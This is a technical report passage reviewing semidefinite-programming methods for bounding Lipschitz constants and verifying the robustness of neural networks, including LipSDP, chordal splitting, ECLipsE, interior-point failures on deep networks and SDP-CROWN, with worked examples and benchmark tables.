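The guarantee is usually looser, because $K$ has to cover the steepest part of the network even if that part is far from the image. Suppose the correct class leads by $1 - \max(x-5, 0)$ and the input $x$ lies within 2 of zero. The lead is always 1 there, but its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the bound guarantees only a lead of at least $1 - 2 = -1$. Changing the norm loosens the guarantee further. If each of 784 pixels may move by $\varepsilon$, the Euclidean radius $r$ is $28\varepsilon$.

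### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019. It compares two forward passes. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between their values in layer $i$. The biases cancel, so the inputs to the neurons of layer $i$ differ by $W_{i-1}\Delta_{i-1}$. If the slope of the activation function always lies between 0 and 1, as for ReLU and tanh, then a change $a$ in a neuron's input and the resulting change $c$ in its output satisfy $c\,(a - c) \ge 0$. Giving each neuron a nonnegative multiplier and adding up the layer yields

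$$\Delta_i^\top \Lambda_i \,(W_{i-1}\Delta_{i-1} - \Delta_i) \ge 0,$$

where $\Lambda_i$ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers.

For two hidden layers, we want to show that $\|\Delta_0\|^2 \ge F\,\|W_2\Delta_2\|^2$ for the largest possible $F$, since this gives the bound $K = 1/\sqrt F$. It is enough that the difference between the two sides is at least the sum of the inequalities for layers 1 and 2, which amounts to the LMI

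$$\begin{bmatrix} I & -\tfrac12 W_0^\top\Lambda_1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12\Lambda_1W_0 & \Lambda_1 & -\tfrac12W_1^\top\Lambda_2 \\ 0 & -\tfrac12\Lambda_2W_1 & \Lambda_2 - F\,W_2^\top W_2 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The matrix is block tridiagonal, so its non-zero blocks appear only on the diagonal and directly beside it. Adding hidden layers extends the same pattern. This is the chain pattern of DeepSDP without the arrow, because the constant 1 cancels when we subtract one forward pass from the other.

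### Chordal-LipSDP

Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split this LMI with the decomposition theorem. They also kept the original LipSDP's multipliers for pairs of hidden neurons, but only for pairs at most $\tau$ places apart in the list of hidden neurons. The parameter $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DeepSDP. Every block except the last has side $n_i + n_{i+1} + \tau$, and a larger $\tau$ was meant to give a tighter bound.

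Their Theorem 3 states that Chordal-LipSDP and the undivided LipSDP have the same optimal value for any fixed $\tau$, so the experiments compare only running times. They used 50 networks with random weights, each with two inputs and two outputs, with widths of 10 to 50 and depths of 5 to 50, counting the output layer. MOSEK solved the problems on a machine with 125 GB of memory.

Chordal-LipSDP was significantly faster at depths of about 20 or more, but not necessarily at depths of 10 or less. At width 50 and depth 10, the sum of the cubed block sides is one-eleventh of the cube of the undivided matrix's side. Xue and colleagues suggest that the overhead of many small constraints and one large equality outweighs such a saving. At depth 50, the sum is about 1/300 of the undivided cube. The split version still needed more resources, and at width 50 and depth 50 with $\tau \ge 8$, the machine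 sometimes terminated the process.

These experiments also help answer whether dualising speeds up the split problem as much as the undivided one, which was unclear from the cart-pole timings. Dualising almost always made the undivided problem, LipSDP, significantly faster but had no noticeable benefit for the split one, Chordal-LipSDP. The plotted LipSDP times are presumably the dualised ones, in which case splitting is faster on deep networks even when LipSDP is solved in its better form.

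### The multipliers that turned out to be invalid

The bounds fell by at least a factor of ten as $\tau$ increased, but most of this part of the experiment no longer counts. The multipliers for pairs of neurons rest on the claim that

$$(c_1 - c_2)\big((a_1 - a_2) - (c_1 - c_2)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $a_1, a_2$ are the changes in two neurons' inputs and $c_1, c_2$ the changes in their outputs. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this is false. Let one ReLU's input rise from $-1.5$ to $0$ and another's from $0$ to $1$. The first output stays at 0 and the second rises by 1, so the left-hand side is

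$$(0 - 1)\big((1.5 - 1) - (0 - 1)\big) = -1.5.$$

(The paper's expression is twice this, or $-3$, although it prints $-2$.)

They also gave a network on which the mistake is fatal. It has two tanh neurons and computes

$$f(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1) - \tfrac12,$$

which is close to a cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Its slope at $x = 1$ is about $-0.93$. Both neurons have the same input weight, so $a_1 = a_2$ and the false inequality becomes $-(c_1 - c_2)^2 \ge 0$. This forces $c_1 = c_2$, and since the change in the output is the difference between $c_1$ and $c_2$, LipSDP "proves" that the output never changes. The two neurons are adjacent in the list, so $\tau = 1$ is already enough for this to happen.

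The similar inequality in DeepSDP is unaffected because it compares two neurons in the same forward pass. LipSDP compares changes that start from different points on the activation curve, so one neuron may be on a flat part and the other on a steep part. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) still lists the pair multipliers as valid for ReLUs, in a constraint that includes the constant 1. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) states the inequality for changes between two passes with diagonal multipliers.

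LipSDP-Neuron, which has one multiplier per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer, which has one per layer, therefore remain sound. The third original variant, LipSDP-Network, which has multipliers for pairs of neurons, is not sound. In a footnote added after publication, Xue and colleagues accept that in general only $\tau = 0$ certifies the Lipschitz constant. The equivalence theorem still holds because it concerns the sparsity pattern, and the timings are still valid. But $\tau$ is no longer useful as a tuning parameter, because a lower value obtained with $\tau \ge 1$ may not be an upper bound.

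### One condition per layer

With only diagonal multipliers, the split has a simple form. Give each layer $i$ a symmetric matrix $X_i$ and require

$$\begin{bmatrix} X_i & -\tfrac12W_i^\top\Lambda_{i+1} \\ -\tfrac12\Lambda_{i+1}W_i & \Lambda_{i+1} - X_{i+1} \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad i = 0, \ldots, L-1,$$

with $X_0 = I$ and $X_L = F\,W_L^\top W_L$. If we place these blocks in their positions in the large matrix and add them up, every other $X_i$ cancels and the LipSDP matrix remains. So $X_i$ records how the diagonal block for layer $i$ is divided between its two cliques. It also measures the size of a change in that layer. The conditions imply

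$$\|\Delta_0\|^2 \ge \Delta_1^\top X_1\Delta_1 \ge \cdots \ge \Delta_L^\top X_L\Delta_L = F\,\|W_L\Delta_L\|^2,$$

so the measured change never grows on its way through the network.

In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) derive an equivalent program, GLipSDP, by treating the layers as time steps of a dynamical system. They prove that GLipSDP gives the same bound as LipSDP for fully connected networks and note that it matches the chordal decomposition.

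The timings of LipSDP and GLipSDP come closer than any others to isolating the effect of splitting. On random networks with 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer, LipSDP was faster up to 8 layers deep, and GLipSDP was faster on deeper networks, up to 64 layers. A second test used 32-layer networks and varied only the number of layers per block, with the same software, solver and laptop. The bound is the same for every block size. Splitting the network into 8 blocks of 4 layers was fastest with 32 neurons per layer, and 4 blocks of 8 layers was fastest with 64.

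Splitting at every layer, the method described for most published verifiers, was not the fastest choice for either network. This fits the earlier operation counts, since each boundary between blocks adds a full symmetric matrix $X_i$ to the unknowns, with 528 distinct entries for a layer of 32 neurons and 2,080 for a layer of 64.

### Convolutional and residual networks

The same chain of conditions extends to other kinds of layer, each with its own LMI. A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. Pauli and colleagues describe it as a system that moves across the image, and use the same small matrix in place of $X_i$ at every position. For a 3 × 3 kernel with 8 channels in and 8 out, the matrix in the condition for the convolution and its activations is 48 × 48, whatever the size of the image. If the same layer is written as a fully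 connected layer on a 14 × 14 image, it has 1,568 neurons, and the matrix for a clique of two such layers is 3,136 × 3,136.

On convolutional networks of this image size, LipSDP ran out of memory for all but the smallest, which had 2 layers and 8 channels. An earlier method by the same group, CLipSDP, also exploits the convolutions but keeps one large LMI for the whole network. GLipSDP gave the same bounds as CLipSDP, and its speed advantage grew with depth. Here, too, the two methods differ only in that GLipSDP splits the LMI along the layers.

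Repeating one matrix across the image can loosen the bound, though the split itself does not. In tests on LeNet-5, a classic digit classifier, Pauli and colleagues also cut the network into parts, bounded each part and multiplied the results. On these parts, LipSDP gave better bounds than GLipSDP because it treated the convolutions as ordinary layers. Applying GLipSDP to the whole network gave the best bound, but on two of the larger classifiers this needed more than 32 GB of memory, even with small blocks.

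This scheme can handle skip connections if they are short. A residual layer adds its input to the output of a small subnetwork, and a single LMI covers both the layer and that subnetwork. This is the same remedy as merging the cliques along a skip connection. On an 18-layer residual network with fully connected layers, GLipSDP's upper bound was very close to an empirical lower bound, so it can have been only slightly loose.

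### Solving the layers in sequence

All the methods so far choose the multipliers for every layer together. A block-tridiagonal matrix also allows a different approach. By repeated elimination, it is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive) exactly when every matrix in a chain of Schur complements is. Define

$$M_0 = I, \qquad M_i = \Lambda_i - \tfrac14\Lambda_iW_{i-1}M_{i-1}^{-1}W_{i-1}^\top\Lambda_i.$$

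The strict version of the LipSDP inequality holds exactly when $M_1, \ldots, M_{L-1}$ and $M_L - F\,W_L^\top W_L$ are positive definite. Once the multipliers are fixed, the best bound is

$$K^2 = \lambda_{\max}\big(W_LM_L^{-1}W_L^\top\big),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Nothing is lost yet. In the language of GLipSDP, $M_i$ is the largest $X_i$ that the earlier layers allow, so the matrices $X_i$ are no longer unknowns.

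The loss comes from choosing the multipliers one layer at a time. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, start with layer 1 and never go back. When their method reaches layer $i$, it knows $M_{i-1}$ and looks one layer ahead, choosing $\Lambda_i$ to maximise the number $c_i$ for which

$$M_i \succeq c_i\,W_i^\top W_i.$$

This is equivalent to minimising $\lambda_{\max}(W_iM_i^{-1}W_i^\top)$, and a further Schur complement turns it into an SDP with a matrix of side $2n_i$ and only $n_i + 1$ unknowns. A second algorithm, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and ignores the weights ahead. Its choice has a closed formula,

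$$\Lambda_i = \frac{2}{\sigma_i}\,I, \qquad \sigma_i = \lambda_{\max}\big(W_{i-1}M_{i-1}^{-1}W_{i-1}^\top\big),$$

so it solves no SDPs at all. With this choice the smallest eigenvalue of $M_i$ is at least $1/\sigma_i$, and hence $\sigma_{i+1} \le \sigma_i\|W_i\|^2$. The final bound is therefore never worse than the product of the largest singular values.

### One step with numbers

Take a network with one input and two hidden layers of two neurons:

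$$a = b = \max(x_0, 0), \qquad c = \max(a, 0), \quad d = \max(b, 0), \qquad \text{output} = c.$$

The output is $\max(x_0, 0)$, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. With multipliers $p$ and $q$ for $a$ and $b$, the first step of the recursion gives

$$M_1 = \begin{bmatrix} p & 0 \\ 0 & q \end{bmatrix} - \frac14\begin{bmatrix} p^2 & pq \\ pq & q^2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The weights from layer 1 to layer 2 form the identity matrix, so ECLipsE maximises the smallest eigenvalue of $M_1$. The best choice is $p = q = 1$:

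$$M_1 = \frac14\begin{bmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M_1^{-1} = \frac12\begin{bmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

In the second step, only $c$ affects the output, so the multiplier for $d$ should be as close to zero as possible. With multiplier $r$ for $c$, the relevant entry of $M_2$ approaches $r - \tfrac38r^2$. Its maximum is $\tfrac23$, at $r = \tfrac43$, which gives $K^2 = \tfrac32$.

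LipSDP does better by setting $p = r = 2$ and giving $b$ and $d$ no weight. Both steps of the chain for $a$ and $c$ then give $2 - 1 = 1$, so $K = 1$. ECLipsE could not make this choice in its first step because that step does not use the output weights, the only place where $a$ and $b$ differ.

| Method | Bound on $K$ |
|---|---|
| Product of largest singular values | 1.41 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.29 |
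| ECLipsE | 1.22 |
| LipSDP, joint optimum | 1.00 |

### How much looser and how much faster

Xu and Sivaranjani call this loss unavoidable but minor, and in their experiments it was much smaller than the 22% in the example. They used random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output, and ran the algorithms on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The table gives some of the bounds as a fraction of the product of singular values, along with the running times. LipSDP here means LipSDP-Neuron, the number of layers includes the output layer, and a dash means there is no result for the undivided problem.

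| Layers × width | LipSDP | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 80 | 0.765, 303 s | 0.765, 28 s | 0.881, 0.05 s |
| 50 × 20 | 0.379, 83 s | 0.382, 17 s | 0.621, 0.006 s |
| 50 × 40 | 0.525, 499 s | 0.527, 28 s | 0.735, 0.04 s |
| 100 × 80 | – | 0.557, 157 s | 0.751, 0.14 s |
| 50 × 200 | – | 0.773, 1,387 s | 0.884, 0.6 s |
| 50 × 1,000 | – | over 30 min | 0.912, 16 s |

Wherever both finished, ECLipsE's bound was within about 1% of LipSDP's, with the largest gap on a network with 75 layers of 20 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast was similarly close to LipSDP-Layer, which also uses one multiplier per layer, and was thousands of times faster on the larger networks. But restricting each layer to one multiplier makes the bound much looser in a deep network. On 50 layers of 20 neurons, ECLipsE-Fast's bound was 64% higher than LipSDP-Neuron's. On digit classifiers with three layers, all the algorithms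 gave very similar bounds.

These results don't show how close the bounds are to the true constants. Xu and Sivaranjani describe CPLip, a method whose running time grows very quickly with depth, as the most accurate on small networks. However, its bounds in their tables are almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's in every case, which looks more like a difference in scaling than a gain in tightness.

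For $L$ hidden layers of width $w$, the estimated work is $L^4w^4$ for LipSDP, $Lw^4$ for ECLipsE and $Lw^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast. Solving in sequence therefore reduces the growth with depth from $L^4$ to $L$, but the growth with width stays at $w^4$ unless one also gives up the separate multipliers. Consistent with these estimates, ECLipsE took under three minutes on 100 layers of 80 neurons but failed on 50 layers of 300.

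The comparison with exact splitting is less clear. Xu and Sivaranjani left out Chordal-LipSDP because only its $\tau = 0$ case is valid, but that case has the same optimum as LipSDP-Neuron and would have been the most informative comparison. GLipSDP is also exact, and Pauli and colleagues ran it on networks of up to 64 layers. Compared with solving the undivided LMI, ECLipsE handles far deeper networks, with bounds about 1% looser. Neither group timed ECLipsE and exact splitting side by side, so it is unknown how much of that advantage would remain against an exact split with well-chosen blocks.

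## Where solvers stop: network size, numerical failure and competing methods

Splitting removes the one large matrix, but SDP verifiers can still handle only small networks. The table lists the largest networks on which each approach returned an answer in the experiments described so far. It also includes a comparison by Chiu and colleagues of SDP methods with bound propagation, which carries linear bounds on the neurons from layer to layer without solving an SDP.

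| Approach | Hidden neurons | Hidden layers | Hardware | Year | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided, SDP-IP | 1,600 | 8 | 64-core CPU, 264 GB | 2026 | A |
| Split, RLT-SDP | 7,168 | 7 | CPU, 128 GB | 2022 | A |
| Undivided, dualised DeepSDP | up to 4,800 | 120 | 80-core CPU, 692 GB | 2022 | B |
| Split, Chordal-DeepSDP-2 | 4,800 | 120 | 80-core CPU, 692 GB | 2022 | B |
| Undivided, LipSDP-Neuron | 1,960 | 49 | laptop, 16 GB | 2024 | C |
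| Layers in sequence, ECLipsE | 7,920 | 99 | laptop, 16 GB | 2024 | C |
| Low-rank SDP, BM-Full | small digit classifier | – | V100 GPU | 2025 | D |
| Bound propagation, α-CROWN | 65,000 | 8 | V100 GPU | 2025 | D |
| SDP-CROWN | 65,000 | 8 | V100 GPU | 2025 | D |

Sizes are comparable only between rows with the same task letter. Task A is the robustness of digit classifiers when each pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$, B is the final position of the cart, C is a Lipschitz constant, and D is robustness when the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation is limited.

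Even among results for the same task, the rows make splitting look more effective than it was. RLT-SDP's networks were easy to bound, and pruning had removed many of their neurons before the solver started. On the cart-pole networks, splitting made the deep cases faster, but the same plot, which covers up to 30 steps, also includes the dualised program without splitting. ECLipsE also produces slightly looser bounds.

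Low-rank solvers, such as BM-Full, write the matrix as a product of thin factors so that they never store it in full. First-order solvers use only gradients, so each step takes little computation. According to Chiu and colleagues, both kinds are still too slow for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, even on GPUs.

The network with 65,000 neurons is ConvLarge, a classifier of small colour photographs with six convolutional and three fully connected layers. If its neurons were spread evenly, each hidden layer would have about 8,000, and LayerSDP would need 32 million consistency equations for every shared layer. In the Schur complement system, storing half of the dense block for one shared layer would take about 4,000 terabytes. Width therefore still limits the split methods, as expected from the operation counts.

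### Deep networks and the missing interior

Interior-point solvers can also fail on narrow networks. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found that these solvers stop working at about ten layers, even with 20 neurons per layer.

An interior-point method needs a strictly feasible point, meaning a matrix $P$ that satisfies the constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. If every feasible matrix has a zero eigenvalue, the solver's penalty is infinite at all of them, so the method has no path to follow.

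Ueda and colleagues measured how far inside the positive semidefinite cone the relaxation allows $P$ to lie by maximizing the smallest eigenvalue over all feasible $P$. They shrank the images to 5 × 5 pixels to make a solver with 512-bit arithmetic practical. They repeated the test without the ReLU equations, and then without the interval bounds on hidden neurons. The table gives the average eigenvalue they found.

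| Layers | SDP-IP | Without ReLU equations | Without hidden-layer bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 4 | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 6 | $8.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 8 | $3.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 10 | $-4.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | $9.9 \times 10^{-11}$ | $8.6 \times 10^{-10}$ |
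| 12 | $-8.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | $8.9 \times 10^{-13}$ | $-4.1 \times 10^{-10}$ |

The solver finished 98% of the MNIST problems at eight layers, but only 18% at ten and 2% at twelve.

The negative entries must be numerical errors, because every real forward pass gives a feasible matrix with no negative eigenvalue. So the figures for ten and twelve layers show that the true value is tiny, but not that it is zero. Without the ReLU equations, the value keeps shrinking but stays positive. The interior may therefore become extremely thin rather than vanish, which makes little difference to a solver using double precision.

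Ueda and colleagues also tested four networks from earlier verification papers and concluded that the problem affects all of them. This evidence is weaker because they solved one instance per network, in double precision. The results ranged from $-1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, so the errors were as large as the positive values.

### Why the room shrinks

One of the paper's two explanations concerns neurons that are always off. As in the argument for pruning, an upper bound of 0 on a neuron $x$ forces $P[x^2] = 0$, which gives $P$ a zero eigenvalue. Verifiers delete the neurons they detect as off, but Ueda and colleagues argue that a single undetected one is enough to remove the interior.

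That doesn't follow, because the constraint contains the computed bound, which is positive for an undetected neuron. The first small network in this report, with $x_1 = \max(x_0, 0)$ and $x_2 = \max(-4x_1, 0)$, is a counterexample. Its neuron $x_2$ is always off, yet

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac18 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac18 & -\tfrac18 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac18 & \tfrac18 & -\tfrac1{32} \\ \tfrac18 & -\tfrac18 & -\tfrac1{32} & \tfrac18 \end{bmatrix}$$

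satisfies the equations of SDP-IP, satisfies all its inequalities strictly, and has only positive eigenvalues. It would still do so if the verifier added a loose upper bound of 2 on $x_2$.

The other explanation concerns neurons with small incoming weights. Let $z = Wx' + b$ be the input to a neuron $x$. The ReLU equation says that $P[x^2] = P[xz]$, and therefore

$$P[x^2] = P[z^2] - P[(x - z)^2] \le P[z^2].$$

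The right-hand side is at most the squared length of the neuron's weights and bias, multiplied by one plus the sum of the squares in the previous layer. The smallest eigenvalue of $P$ is at most every diagonal entry, so one neuron with tiny weights makes $P$ nearly singular.

This bound is correct but too weak to explain the measurements. It could account for the value at eight layers only if some neuron's weights and bias had a combined length below $6 \times 10^{-5}$. It also does not explain why the eigenvalue falls by a factor of 12 to 23 with every two layers.

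Narrow intervals are probably part of the answer. If $l \le x \le u$, the interval constraint implies

$$P[x^2] - P[x]^2 \le (P[x] - l)(u - P[x]) \le \tfrac14 (u-l)^2.$$

The left-hand side is the value of the quadratic form of $P$ at a vector of length at least 1, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most $(u-l)^2/4$. For a pixel whose value can change by $\varepsilon$ in either direction, this bound is $\varepsilon^2$. Small perturbations therefore keep the smallest eigenvalue small even before the first hidden layer, and a deep network has more neurons that might have a narrow range.

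A thin interior also makes the dual problem harder. Suppose that $0 \le x \le u$, and that we want to prove $x \le u$ from the quadratic fact $ux - x^2 \ge 0$ alone. The proof is

$$u - x - \tfrac1u\,(ux - x^2) = \tfrac1u\,(x-u)^2 \ge 0,$$

and no multiplier other than $1/u$ works. With $u = 10^{-5}$, the multiplier is 100,000. When $u = 0$, no finite multiplier proves $x \le 0$: a multiplier $\lambda$ proves only $x \le 1/(4\lambda)$. The solver then has to chase multipliers that grow without limit, while rounding errors grow with them.

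### Five remedies

Ueda and colleagues tried five changes to SDP-IP on full-size digit images, now with an ordinary double-precision solver. They counted a problem as solved if the primal and dual objectives agreed to within $10^{-6}$. For networks of up to six layers, every method solved at least 98% of the problems. The table gives the rates for deeper networks.

| Method | Change to the relaxation | 8 layers | 10 | 12 | 16 |
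|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-IP | none | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| LayerSDP | split, with linear cuts | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| B-Remove | no bounds on hidden neurons | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| ε-SDP | ReLU equations may be off by 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| LeakySDP | neurons may be slightly negative | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| D-Scale | each neuron divided by its upper bound | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
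| W-Scale | weights rescaled so that no row is small | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven depths, SDP-IP failed on 144 of 350 problems (41%), and B-Remove solved 127 of those 144 (88%). The abstract reports both percentages. Solving a problem does not necessarily verify the image, since the bound may still be negative.

Both scaling methods did worse than SDP-IP. Scaling cannot create an interior where there is none, because it multiplies $P$ on both sides by an invertible diagonal matrix. W-Scale also removes the small weights that, in theory, cause the numerical problems, so its failure suggests they were not the main cause.

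B-Remove is the most successful remedy, but it may not work for the reason given. It solves the program in the last column of the earlier table, where the solver found no measurable interior at twelve layers, yet B-Remove solved every problem at that depth. The two experiments used different image sizes and solvers, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a missing interior alone does not seem to predict failure.

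The bounds on hidden neurons also probably matter more than Ueda and colleagues suggest. They found that removing these bounds barely changed the optimal value, but they averaged only over problems that every method solved, which excludes nearly all networks with ten or more layers. Their claim also conflicts with experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, in which SDP-IP certified few examples without the bounds.

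In the small network, removing the bound $0 \le x_1 \le 1$ weakens the lower bound on the output from $-\tfrac14$ to $-\tfrac74$. With the bound on $x_1$, SDP-IP allowed $p_2$ to reach $\tfrac12$. Without it, the average of the vectors $(1, 1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, -1, 4)$ becomes feasible, so $p_2$ can reach 2.

A more principled remedy is facial reduction, which rewrites the program in fewer dimensions so that an interior exists. The simplest case is deleting a neuron known to be off. Ueda and colleagues did not try the general method because it requires solving further SDPs, which may be just as unstable.

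### What splitting does to the interior

LayerSDP failed slightly earlier than SDP-IP. Splitting might make the problem worse, but the linear cuts that LayerSDP also adds might be the cause instead, and nobody seems to have tested splitting without them.

In theory, an exact split has a strictly feasible point if and only if the undivided program has one. If $P$ is positive definite, so are all its blocks. Conversely, if the blocks are positive definite, so are the Schur complements in the gluing formula, and the formula therefore produces a positive definite full matrix. The smallest eigenvalue of a block is also never below that of the whole matrix, so splitting cannot reduce the margin of strict feasibility, as measured in the first table.

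The cuts are a more likely cause. For a neuron that is always on, SDP-IP already requires $P[x] \ge P[z]$, and the cut adds $P[x] \le P[z]$. An interior-point solver gives each inequality a positive slack variable, but these two can both hold only with zero slack. So a single neuron that is always on removes the strict interior of LayerSDP, whatever the depth of the network. Replacing the pair of inequalities with one equation would avoid this.

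Splitting could still hurt in other ways, because it adds many equations, some of them redundant or nearly so. One could test this by solving SDP-IP both whole and in blocks, with the same constraints and solver, on networks with eight to twelve layers.

### From a solver's answer to a proof

A solver stops when the errors are small rather than zero, so its reported success is not a proof. Ueda and colleagues rejected MOSEK because its settings permit small violations of the equations and slightly negative eigenvalues. They observed equations that were off by about $10 \times 10^{-6}$. Many of the benchmarks in the previous sections used MOSEK.

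Even an exact matrix $P$ would not be a proof, because SDP-IP is a minimisation and the value at any feasible $P$ is at or above the minimum. Verification requires a lower bound on the minimum, which only the dual multipliers can provide.

In the standard form, the dual solution $y$ gives the lower bound $b^\top y$ if $Z = C - \sum_i y_iA_i$ is PSD. Suppose that the solver returns a $y$ for which the smallest eigenvalue of $Z$ is $-\delta$ instead. Then $Z + \delta I$ is PSD, and every feasible $P$ satisfies

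$$\langle C, P \rangle = b^\top y + \langle Z, P \rangle \ge b^\top y - \delta\,\mathrm{tr}(P),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(P)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The interval constraints limit each entry $P[x^2]$ to the larger of $l^2$ and $u^2$. Adding up these limits, plus 1 for the constant, gives a number $R$ that $\mathrm{tr}(P)$ cannot exceed. Hence

$$b^\top y - \delta R$$

is a safe lower bound, however badly the solver converged. If a multiplier for an inequality has the wrong sign, we first set it to zero. We also need a rigorous estimate of $\delta$ that allows for rounding.

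The proof for the small network shows the repair at work. With the exact multipliers $2$ and $-\tfrac12$, it gave $x_2 \le \tfrac12$. If a solver returns $1.99$ instead of $2$, the identity becomes

$$x_2 - \tfrac12 + 1.99\,(x_1 - x_1^2) - \tfrac12\,(x_2^2 + 4x_1x_2) = -\tfrac12(1 - 2x_1 - x_2)^2 - 0.01\,x_1 + 0.01\,x_1^2.$$

The right-hand side can now be positive when $x_1$ is large, so the old argument fails. But $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1, so the excess is at most $0.01$ and $x_2 \le 0.51$ must hold.

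The correction is usually small. For 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, the inputs contribute about 784 to $R$, so an error of $\delta = 10^{-8}$ requires a correction of less than $10^{-5}$, not counting the hidden neurons. The same correction works for an SDP without bounds on the hidden neurons, because the verifier can still use bounds that were left out of the SDP.

The repair also works for split programs. Each block has its own dual matrix, $\delta_k$ and $R_k$, and the safe bound subtracts $\sum_k \delta_kR_k$. The multipliers for the consistency constraints may take any values, so the bound holds even if the solver's blocks are slightly inconsistent. Checking eigenvalues takes much less computation on the blocks than on the full matrix.

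### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN handles larger networks differently, by keeping bound propagation and using a small SDP only to derive a better formula for each layer.

Bound propagation replaces the ReLUs of a layer with a linear function that never exceeds the quantity to be bounded. It then substitutes the previous layer's equations and repeats the process until it reaches a linear function of the inputs, which is easy to minimise. α-CROWN, a widely used version, also adjusts the slopes of the linear functions that replace the ReLUs to tighten the bound.

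This method works well when each input has its own interval, but badly when the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited, because it first encloses the ball of permitted inputs in a box. In $n$ dimensions, the box's corners are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

Take $f = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ on the ball $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$. On the enclosing box, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \tfrac12(x+1)$, which gives

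$$f \ge -\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) - 1.$$

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12(x + |x|)$ and $|x_1| + |x_2| \le \sqrt2$ on the ball, the constant can rise from $-1$ to about $-0.71$. Minimising over the ball then gives $-1.41$, the true minimum, instead of $-1.71$. With $n$ neurons, the constant can improve by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$.

SDP-CROWN finds this better constant with one extra multiplier $\lambda$ per layer, whereas a full SDP has on the order of $n^2$ unknowns. In the example, every $\lambda > 0$ satisfies $|x| \le \lambda x^2 + 1/(4\lambda)$. Adding this up for the two neurons and using $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$ gives the constant

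$$-\tfrac12\Big(\lambda + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big).$$

The best choice, $\lambda = \sqrt{1/2}$, gives $-0.71$, but $\lambda = 1$ still gives a valid constant of $-0.75$. The verifier can therefore stop improving $\lambda$ at any time and still have a sound bound, apart from rounding errors in evaluating the formula.

The derivation applies the decomposition theorem to a very small matrix. Chiu and colleagues write each neuron's input as $u - v$, with $u, v \ge 0$ and $uv = 0$, which gives a 3 by 3 matrix for $1$, $u$ and $v$ whose $uv$ entry is zero. The theorem splits this matrix into two 2 by 2 matrices that divide the constant entry between them and are simple enough to solve by hand.

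### Results against SDP methods

Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to have a small Lipschitz constant and tested 200 images on each. The table gives verified accuracy and, where reported, the time per image. For LipSDP, the time is instead the total for computing the Lipschitz constant. The bound propagation column gives the best result from four methods, three of which also divide the problem into cases (branch-and-bound).

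| Network | Attack limit | SDP-CROWN | Bound propagation | Product of norms | LipSDP | BM-Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 54% | 32.5%, 2.5 s | 41%, 173 s | 29% | 30.5%, 62 s | 53%, 0.3 h |
| ConvSmall, digits | 84.5% | 81.5%, 12 s | 19.5%, 248 s | 77.5% | 78.5%, 0.9 h | – |
| CNN-C, colour | 47% | 42.5%, 10 s | 36%, 101 s | 36.5% | 38.5%, 1 h | – |
| ConvLarge, colour | 72.5% | 63.5%, 73 s | 6%, 286 s | 47.5% | – | – |

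On ConvLarge, which has 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN far outperformed the other bound-propagation methods. But the product of the layers' norms, the crudest Lipschitz bound, verified 47.5% of the images and took about a second to compute. Much of the success on this network therefore comes from how it was trained.

In the only direct comparison with a full relaxation, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% of the images on the MLP, while BM-Full verified 53%. This doesn't support the claim in SDP-CROWN's abstract that it approaches the tightness of computationally intensive SDP methods. SDP-CROWN beat LipSDP on every network where both ran, but LipSDP bounds the whole network's Lipschitz constant rather than the margin near one image.

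These results also have little bearing on the LayerSDP benchmarks, in which each pixel has its own interval. On such a box, α-CROWN's slopes and constants are already essentially the best possible for each neuron. Enclosing the box in a ball would only loosen the bounds, so SDP-CROWN offers no improvement in the first layer.

### Networks with large Lipschitz constants

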